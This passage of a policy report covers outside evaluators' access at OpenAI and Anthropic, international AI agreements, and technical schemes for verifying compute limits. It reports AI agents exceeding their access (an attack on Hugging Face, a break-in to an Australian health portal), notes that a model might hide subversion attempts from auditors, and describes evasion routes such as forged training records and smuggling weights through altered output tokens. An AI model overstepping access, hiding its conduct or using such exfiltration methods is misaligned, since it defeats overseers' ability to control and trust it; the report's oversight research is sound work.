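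An unusual rule in Apollo's contract limits what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the assessors' announcements. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, for example in the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo has no independent proof, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't disclose that the system was switched off.

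The rule guards against mistakes, since an employee may be misinformed. Apollo could instead label such claims as unconfirmed, as journalists do, but the contract doesn't allow it.

| | Forum's conditions | Anthropic, for METR | OpenAI, for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of senior staff who assess similar risks | Roughly equal to that of the risk assessment teams, without model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each agreed question |
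| Contact with staff | Candid conversations, one to one | As with a colleague, apart from the excluded subjects | For Apollo, pre-approved employees, with others on request |
| Funding | Secure, and never dependent on the findings | METR pays for its own work | METR takes no money from AI companies; unclear for the others |
| Choice of questions | Several evaluators across the main risks, free to choose reasonable methods | METR can report on risks, incidents and company practices | Agreed beforehand; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
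| Redaction | Time-limited, and only for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR can criticise publicly | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Right to publish | Full editorial control | No veto by Anthropic | Apollo will publish two reports under the rule on staff conversations; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

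Anthropic's terms for METR come close to meeting the Forum's conditions, and the main gap in access is model architecture. Its terms for SecureBio do not come close, so leaving out the lower tiers of access would overstate how well Anthropic meets the conditions. OpenAI meets the condition about involving several organisations better than Anthropic did in October, when METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access.

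The assessors seem to have had little power to insist on more. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted much narrower terms. METR's assignment was also narrower than the one it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

### Criticism of OpenAI's terms

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Reading Slack could help in a similar way, because the assessors can only request documents they know about.

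Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the members of some assessors' teams and has the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but said they did not fulfil Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but did not mention the promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

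A lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose such narrow terms. The Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already given one evaluator much broader access. Security may be part of the explanation, since OpenAI had just had a serious breach of its own.

### The dismissed researchers and California's lawsuit

Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

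All three criticised the new programme, saying that its structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things and that it retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

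Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. OpenAI may have had good grounds, because outside evaluation depends on people respecting agreed limits, and the three researchers have an obvious reason to criticize their former employer. But other employees may now be afraid to speak freely to an assessor, and a list of approved contacts won't reassure them. Clear written rules on what staff may say would protect both the employees and OpenAI's secrets.

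In the same week as the announcement, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. The state still has to prove these allegations. Unlike the assessors, California can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents.

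### What the first assessments could find

Time is less of a constraint than it was in August. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total. Apollo's six people will have around 500 working days over four months. They will probably still need AI agents to read most of the records, and whoever checks those agents' work will face the same difficulties METR did.

Finding an attempt at subversion would be strong evidence whatever the limits on Apollo's access, but finding none would cover only the models and records it saw. A model that hid its attempts well might leave no trace in those records, which is why Apollo's question about detecting a model's reasoning is important.

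Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four pilots examines whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Auditors in Illinois will have to check this. METR's agreement with Anthropic covers Anthropic's practices, so it could provide an early example of such a check.

METR is working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, which allows a rough comparison. If its OpenAI report leaves many more questions open than its Anthropic report because of missing records or interviews, readers will see some of the effects of narrower access. The comparison can't be exact, because METR is looking at one training run at OpenAI and at the whole company's risks at Anthropic. It also can't show whether embedded evaluators make AI safer, because there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat, and both AI companies volunteered and chose their own evaluators.

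Few results were available by the end of 2026. SecureBio's opinion on an earlier Risk Report and METR's August investigation both came before the autumn agreements. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of its models, which raised fears about AI systems building their successors, but does not say who wrote it. It is unclear whether METR has published anything from its new position inside Anthropic. If the OpenAI pilots began when the company announced them, Transluce would finish around the end of December and Apollo around mid-March 2027.

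## How states could agree on the measures, 2023 to 2026

Illinois can require a developer to hire an auditor only if the developer falls under Illinois law, but AI systems can do damage far outside the state. Australia said that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Australian government had little control over how OpenAI, based in San Francisco, isolated its agents.

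Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, give two further reasons for governments to act together. Competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and because the supply chain for AI chips is global, one country would struggle to check compliance alone.

Developers can also move, so if one state demands a costly audit before training, a company may train its next model elsewhere. This threat is weaker against a large market such as the EU, whose AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model there, wherever it was trained. But the Act generally doesn't apply to a model that a foreign company uses only in its own offices, and most of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased model.

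Companies have their own reason to want states to agree. If ten jurisdictions each required a basic outside audit, the audits would together cost $3 million to $6 million per system by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. A large developer can afford that, but a start-up might not be able to. Ten teams would also repeat each other's work in a field that is short of evaluators.

### Common standards and joint tests

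A shared standard is the least binding way for states to agree, because no government has to change its laws. American and Chinese experts both take part in the AI committee of ISO and IEC, and a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 means the same in Canada as in Japan. However, countries that use the standard have agreed only on procedures, not on a level of safety.

Public AI institutes have tested models together. Their network dates from 2024 and has members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

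In an exercise led by Singapore, nine of the members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and had both people and a language model judge the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages and for some types of harm than others, and the language model's reliability as a judge also varied. A model that passes in English may therefore fail in Telugu, and two institutes using different judges could score it differently.

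In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. Members also discussed unsolved problems in testing agents. The network can recommend methods but can't make a developer hand over a model.

### The Hiroshima code

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, named after Hiroshima, where work on it began. Its 11 points include testing models, publishing their limitations and sharing information about incidents. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed reports, as did Japanese companies including Fujitsu and NEC.

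Companies describe their own practices in these reports, so readers face the same problem as with the White House commitments of 2023. But the questionnaire makes comparison easier, because every company answers the same questions and vague answers stand out.

### Recognising another country's audits

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's inspections as if they were its own. The EU and the United States already do this for many medicine factory inspections. For AI, a British assessor could examine a model once, and Canadian and Japanese regulators could rely on the result.

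The governments would first have to agree on what auditors should find out. In Illinois a developer will pass its audit if it has followed its own safety plan, so the EU's AI Office would learn little about systemic risks from the result. Each government would also have to trust auditors that it had not licensed and that the developer may have chosen and paid.

Scholefield and colleagues also review a stronger version that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. An international body would certify jurisdictions whose rules met its standard, and member states could refuse imports containing AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Countries that wanted to sell to members would then have a reason to adopt rules that met the standard, but a country with a very large domestic market would feel little pressure to do so.

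### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The member states had negotiated it over two years with the EU and 11 other states, including the US and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Parties to the treaty must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with measures that match the severity and likelihood of the harm.

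The EU, the US, the UK, Canada and Japan have signed the treaty, but it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By September 2026 only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The European Parliament had backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, as Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη* reports. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are.

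Portfolio draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty as soon as they sign it, but most obligations begin only at ratification, which can require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Before ratifying, governments need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification would start a conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but might gradually develop shared expectations that governments would find hard to ignore.

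The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet available to users is also mostly exempt. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take other measures towards the same goals. The treaty would therefore not oblige a frontier developer to admit outside evaluators before releasing a model, even if it were in force.

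### The UN and two declarations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies, neither of which can make rules. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises the evidence each year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want developers to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

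Twenty-two leaders had signed at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, and others could join later. The US, China, Britain and France had not signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an institution. The call doesn't specify the thresholds or create any legal duty. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

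Britain and France did sign the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. This could make mutual recognition easier, because a regulator can't rely on a foreign test without knowing how the testers ran it.

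The developers also promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. They will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can comply without offering evaluators anything new. OpenAI announced its narrow pilots a week after signing.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US, China, Google and Meta stayed out. President Trump has said the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.) China wants the UN to have the central role, its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global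 governance*. A UN institution could therefore have China's support but not America's.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The channel addresses the danger that one country's AI agents could get into the other's critical infrastructure by accident. The security researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that it is unclear how either government could then assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

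Suppose a Chinese company's agent shuts down an American hospital's computers. The warning would have to travel in stages:

1. The company finds out what happened and tells Chinese officials.
2. The officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.
3. Technical staff in Beijing alert their counterparts in Washington.
4. American officials decide whether they believe the explanation.

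Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule, but its usual deadline of 15 days is much too slow for a hotline. The two governments would also need a common threshold. Triolo thought unauthorised access by an AI agent was a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. If Chan is right, an agent that entered a hospital's network but did no damage might not meet the threshold.

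Chinese negotiators were considering similar questions, according to 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which republished an article from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article proposed common risk grades and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

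The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi did call for AI to remain under human control.

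When Bessent described the understanding, he did not define a "major" action, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is arguably "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first round of AI talks in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether that round took place or whether the channel has any staff yet. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

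### A treaty with the power to order a pause

Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that goes much further than any of these arrangements. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would need audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. The treaty is "conditional" because the network could halt development only if it found the risks unacceptable.

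Computation is a convenient trigger because officials can measure it and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The thresholds in earlier proposals vary widely. Miotti and Wasil suggested 10^21 operations, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25, which is also the EU's figure. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the lowest threshold would cover models far weaker than today's. Some proposals add a second limit, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and one would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25.

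Any fixed computation threshold would go out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years and fall below the EU's threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that states review the threshold at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler suggest every couple of months. Few treaties change that quickly, so the parties would probably have to let a technical body set the number.

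The power to pause raises a harder problem, because the institutes would have to base their decision on inconclusive tests. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The outcome would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will need to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests that would convince sceptics, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial takes time, and the developer could keep working in the meantime. Miotti and Wasil would make the developer show that its model is safe. With present methods, a strict institute might never be satisfied, so the pause could continue indefinitely.

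A treaty would also have to settle whose institute can stop a company. If only the American institute could stop an American company, other countries would have little protection if that institute were lenient. If foreign institutes could outvote it, the US would have to let them halt its most valuable projects, which Trump's administration shows no sign of accepting. In The Straits Times, Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

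### Chesterman's agency

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in 2021. His model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them to make sure they don't divert material to weapons. The AI agency would promote beneficial uses of AI and coordinate states' enforcement of a few global prohibitions.

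This bargain offers something to countries without frontier developers, which would otherwise accept rules and get little in return. It is less attractive to the US and China, which already have the technology. The institution in the September call resembles Chesterman's agency but would have less power, because "convening" states only means calling them to a meeting. Governments might accept such an institution sooner and could add inspections later if they came to trust it. The nuclear agency opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but AI models have changed a great deal in less time.

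### What each measure would give away

States will find it easier to agree on measures that don't reveal secrets or help a rival. The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works:

| Measure | What a state or its companies would give away | Who might gain | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definitions of incidents | Almost nothing | Nobody in particular | Easiest |
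| Alerts about serious incidents | The fact of a failure, and perhaps its cause | A rival able to exploit the same weakness | Fairly easy if alerts are brief |
| Shared testing methods | Some test questions with dangerous content | Developers who train their models to pass | Easy for general methods, hard for biology and cyberattack |
| Published risk assessments | Some commercial information | Companies from states that publish less | Possible |
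| Reports of unrepaired vulnerabilities | A possible means of attack | Intelligence services | Hard |
| Outside audits | Trade secrets and security arrangements | The auditor's home country | Hard unless each state chooses auditors it trusts |
| Tracking or licensing of chips | The location of data centres, or control over them | The country that makes the chips | Very hard |
| Limits on training | The freedom to build larger models | Developers still below the limit, who could catch up | Hardest |

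The incident channel is one of the easier measures, but Triolo told VOA that it would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. An alert could therefore list the systems at risk and what to disconnect, without explaining how the agent got in.

Both governments also think they can win the competition. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the US is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Neither has much reason to accept a limit that would lock in the current order or let the other overtake. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but the presidents still discussed AI safety.

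### A few states first, or China from the start

A small group of like-minded states can move faster and share more. The network of institutes has already run joint tests and written guidance, which would have been harder if its members suspected each other of looking for military secrets. A group with a large combined market could also require audits of every company that wants to sell there, including foreign ones. But friendly states can be slow too, as they have been in ratifying the Council of Europe convention.

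A bigger weakness is that rules agreed without China do not bind the US's closest competitor. American companies can argue that safety rules would make them lose their lead, and Bessent has said that keeping this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China would also have little reason to accept rules written without it. Including China from the start would address both problems, though the text might be vaguer. The US is currently missing from the two autumn declarations too, so inviting China would not be enough to bring in both leading countries.

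Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese account that cooperation through the federal government might be slow and that California could go first. The US Constitution bars California from making treaties, but the state could still informally compare incident definitions or testing methods with Chinese experts.

Different measures can start with different groups of countries. A warning about a runaway agent is useful only if it reaches the government that might mistake the incident for an attack, so any alert system has to include both China and the US from the beginning. Audits can start among allies, because a Canadian regulator can benefit from a British assessor's work whether or not China recognises it. The allies could publish their general testing methods as they go, which would let Chinese institutes try them before anyone asks China to sign an agreement.

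## Checking that states keep an agreement, 2023 to 2026

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 operations until it has passed a safety test. Each government has to find out whether the other is training one in secret. It can't expect to see the other side's models, data and code, because a rival would want to steal them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, wants a scheme that would show one side that the other was following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

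Inspectors would have to:

1. find the data centres;
2. count the chips and keep track of new ones;
3. learn what work the chips did and whether it broke the rules;
4. check that nothing is missing from this account.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge a whole verification scheme by the part least likely to detect a violation, because a state that wants to cheat will look for that part.

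### Finding data centres and counting chips

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. The research organisation Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to catalogue large sites. The sites it found held 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced the ownership of 15.7 million chips (78%) to a company, but a company may keep its chips anywhere. Epoch AI concentrated on sites it could check from public sources. Governments with spy satellites would probably find more, though small sites are much harder to detect.

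Counting chips at the factory may be easier. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noted that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips. An international body could register each chip there, record every sale, and regularly check that randomly chosen chips were still with their registered owners. If nobody could get new chips outside this system, inspectors would need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement began. They would still have to trace the millions of chips sold before then.

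### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's main proposal is a way to learn what work the chips did. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in its memory, and these weights keep changing. A copy of them is therefore evidence of what the chip was working on at that moment. The scheme has five steps:

1. At random moments, the chip copies its part of the weights to the owner's storage and saves a short fingerprint of the copy. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights beforehand.
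2. The owner keeps a record of each training run, including the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner has to produce the matching weights and the training record that led to them.
5. Inspectors re-run a few short stretches of the record. If the results are close to the saved copies, they accept the record and check whether the run broke the rules.

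Shavit assumed one copy every ten days on average. A chip that spent 30 days on a forbidden run would then have a 95% chance of saving at least one copy (1 − e^−3). Larger runs use more chips, so inspectors need to examine fewer of them to catch one that took part. The figures below are for a 90% chance of detection with Nvidia H100 chips:

| Size of training run | Operations | Inspections a year for an owner of 100,000 chips | For 10 million chips |
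|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| A projected larger model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips a year each, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would require about 470 inspectors if those chips were equally fast.

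These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors could allow for this by searching for runs half as large.

Forged records are the harder problem. An owner could, for example, report one long run as several short ones, claiming that the weights at the end of each were a fresh random start for the next. Shavit would require every run to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator, so that inspectors could detect a run that began from trained weights. Owners could also commit to their training data in advance, but this doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model may produce its own data as it trains. Other researchers had already found ways to fool an earlier version of the re-running test, and Shavit left finding a reliable version to future work.

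Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to distinguish this work from AI training, so some chips would have to remain exempt.

### Experiments with re-running

Inspectors may want to check how a state uses a model as well as how it trained one. A language model generates each token partly at random, but inspectors who rerun it can usually reproduce the same tokens if the log includes the "seed" that determined the random choices. Small rounding differences between machines can still make some tokens differ from those in an accurate log.

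*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that allows for these differences. It compares each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same seed. One experiment measured how well the test could detect a provider that had secretly compressed its model to 4 bits per parameter. Within 300 tokens the test reached an AUC above 0.999, meaning a randomly chosen compressed run looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 999 times in 1,000. The AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on how suspicious a run must look before inspectors act. A state hiding forbidden work would also try harder to avoid detection than a provider saving money.

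*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that tolerating a few mismatches could let a thief smuggle out a model's weights by altering tokens in its replies. With a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens, each altered token could carry up to 17 bits.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what the log needs besides a seed: the exact prompt, the model and software versions, the type and arrangement of the chips, the number format, and the other requests the chips were processing at the same time. Even with all this, a replay may not match exactly.

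Training is harder to repeat. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs starting from different random weights will end with different models, both valid. Even with identical starting weights, hardware noise makes long runs drift apart, and repeating one would take as much computing as the original. But inspectors can repeat short stretches if they know the starting weights and the data. *OVIG* (2026) divides a run into stretches between saved copies of the model. A run of 100,000 steps with a copy saved every 100 steps would give inspectors 1,000 stretches to choose from.

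In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined occasional re-runs with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters and reported little extra work for the developer. The largest model was only slightly bigger than the full GPT-2 of 2019.

For *OPEN-1B* (2026), developers designed the whole training run so that an auditor could repeat any step on a single device. Every operation had to produce identical bits on hardware from different makers, and the order of the data could not depend on the number of chips. A state would probably have to adopt similar rules before training began, since it could not apply them to a finished run.

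These experiments show that honest developers can make their work checkable, but they are weaker evidence about dishonest ones. Baker and colleagues describe attacks in which a developer combines records of different runs, invents suitable data, or submits "training" code that only loads finished weights. One defence uses a model's tendency to remember data it has just been trained on. Inspectors can check whether the model remembers the data listed in the record. Researchers have tested such defences only to a limited extent.

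### What 150 re-runs can show

Suppose a state logs every job its chips have done, and 2% of the jobs break the rules. Inspectors choose 150 jobs at random and re-run them. The chance that they pick only permitted jobs is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. This is true whether the log contains 10,000 jobs or 10 million.

If the state leaves the forbidden jobs out of the log, the chance falls to zero. Re-running more of the remaining jobs wouldn't help.

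The check may also miss violations. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to 78% (1 − 0.99^150), and if it detects one in ten, to 26%. A check that wrongly flags 1% of permitted jobs would also raise one or two false alarms in every 150, even for a state that had done nothing wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and only later demand a pause or impose partial penalties.

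Sampling jobs at random is also a poor way to look for one large training run. If the run is a single entry among 10,000, inspectors who choose 150 entries have only a 1.5% chance of picking it. They should instead choose random hours of chip time and check what the chip was doing. If the run took 2% of all chip time, checking 150 random hours would again give them a 95% chance of finding it.

### Looking for work missing from the log

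Inspectors need evidence from outside the log to find undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint and a time for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for the traffic.

Chips also draw different amounts of power for different kinds of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from one Nvidia H200 chip to study whether inspectors could use these differences to check declarations. Inspectors would have to make the method work across thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to disguise their power use.

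Inspectors could also account for a state's computing power, as level 3 auditors would for a company's. This is difficult because chips run at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of their theoretical maximum speed. If a state with 100,000 H100s says its training ran at 40% of the maximum when it really ran at 50%, the declared work needed only 80,000 of the chips. In a year the other 20,000 could do about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit in the example. Inspectors could assume that every state runs its chips efficiently, but they would then suspect honest states with less skilled engineers.

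### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Each layer would address the whole problem on its own, so that one could detect what another missed. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts, but their working paper had not gone through formal peer review.

| Layer | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Readiness and cost |
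|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which programs, models and data each chip used | Exploit a flaw in the chip, or have the manufacturer plant one | Some features are on sale but probably not secure enough; replacing 4 million chips could cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypt the data, or use connections without taps | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned equipment around the chips |
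| Power and other sensors, with re-running | False declarations and unexplained chip time | Forge records or exaggerate how much computing a job needed | Needs research, perhaps millions of sensors, and separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything that employees know | Use a small, loyal group | Could start soon and cheaply |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Choose people who lie well | Could start soon and cheaply |
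| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Counterintelligence | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

The verification layers that depend on people could start soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. A government would find it hard to keep that many people quiet, though fewer may need to know as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest sending all relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

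Taps and sensors can't detect anything at a site that inspectors don't know about. For hidden sites, these two layers rely on tracking chips or on servers that refuse to run forbidden work, as in the stricter version of FlexHEG.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every way of cheating they identified. This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a successful test would be, because many of the devices do not exist yet and skilled attackers have not been able to try to defeat them.

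In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) considered five families of possible agreements and asked how states could verify each, since different rules need different evidence. According to IAPS, two of whose staff and consultants contributed, the assessment made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics to make its conclusions more robust. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

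### Comparison with nuclear inspections

Shavit compares AI chips with the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how long they run and how engineers arrange them. Governments nevertheless set up inspections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA combines records of nuclear material with visits, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples.

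Several of these practices would suit data centres. IAEA inspectors check a building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, and the same checks could help find concealed chips. The inspectors also use cameras that show signs of tampering. But the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, so AI inspectors would probably need their help too.

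*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside but had different warheads. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and experts from both sides could agree on a physical measurement to tell the two apart. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model will do harm. Inspectors may be able to prove that a model used fewer than 10^26 operations, but this doesn't prove that it is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on computation as a stand-in for safety because AI safety is still poorly understood.

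### Small training runs and hidden sites

Efficient training methods may let a state build a dangerous model with fewer chips. In Shavit's scheme, detecting a run that uses a tenth of the computation requires about ten times as many inspections. The scheme also can't detect someone copying a finished model, or adapting it on a few ordinary graphics cards. Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Since any fixed limit on computation goes out of date, they think verification should mainly give states time to prepare defences against the newest models.

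A state could also spread one training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites three versions of DiLoCo published between 2023 and 2026. This method reduces the communication needed between groups of chips during training. Spreading out a run makes satellite images less useful, but Shavit's snapshots would still work if the state used registered chips. The state could avoid the register by using consumer graphics cards, but in 2023 a leading card exchanged data with other chips at only 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for an H100, so large runs on such cards would have been slow and expensive.

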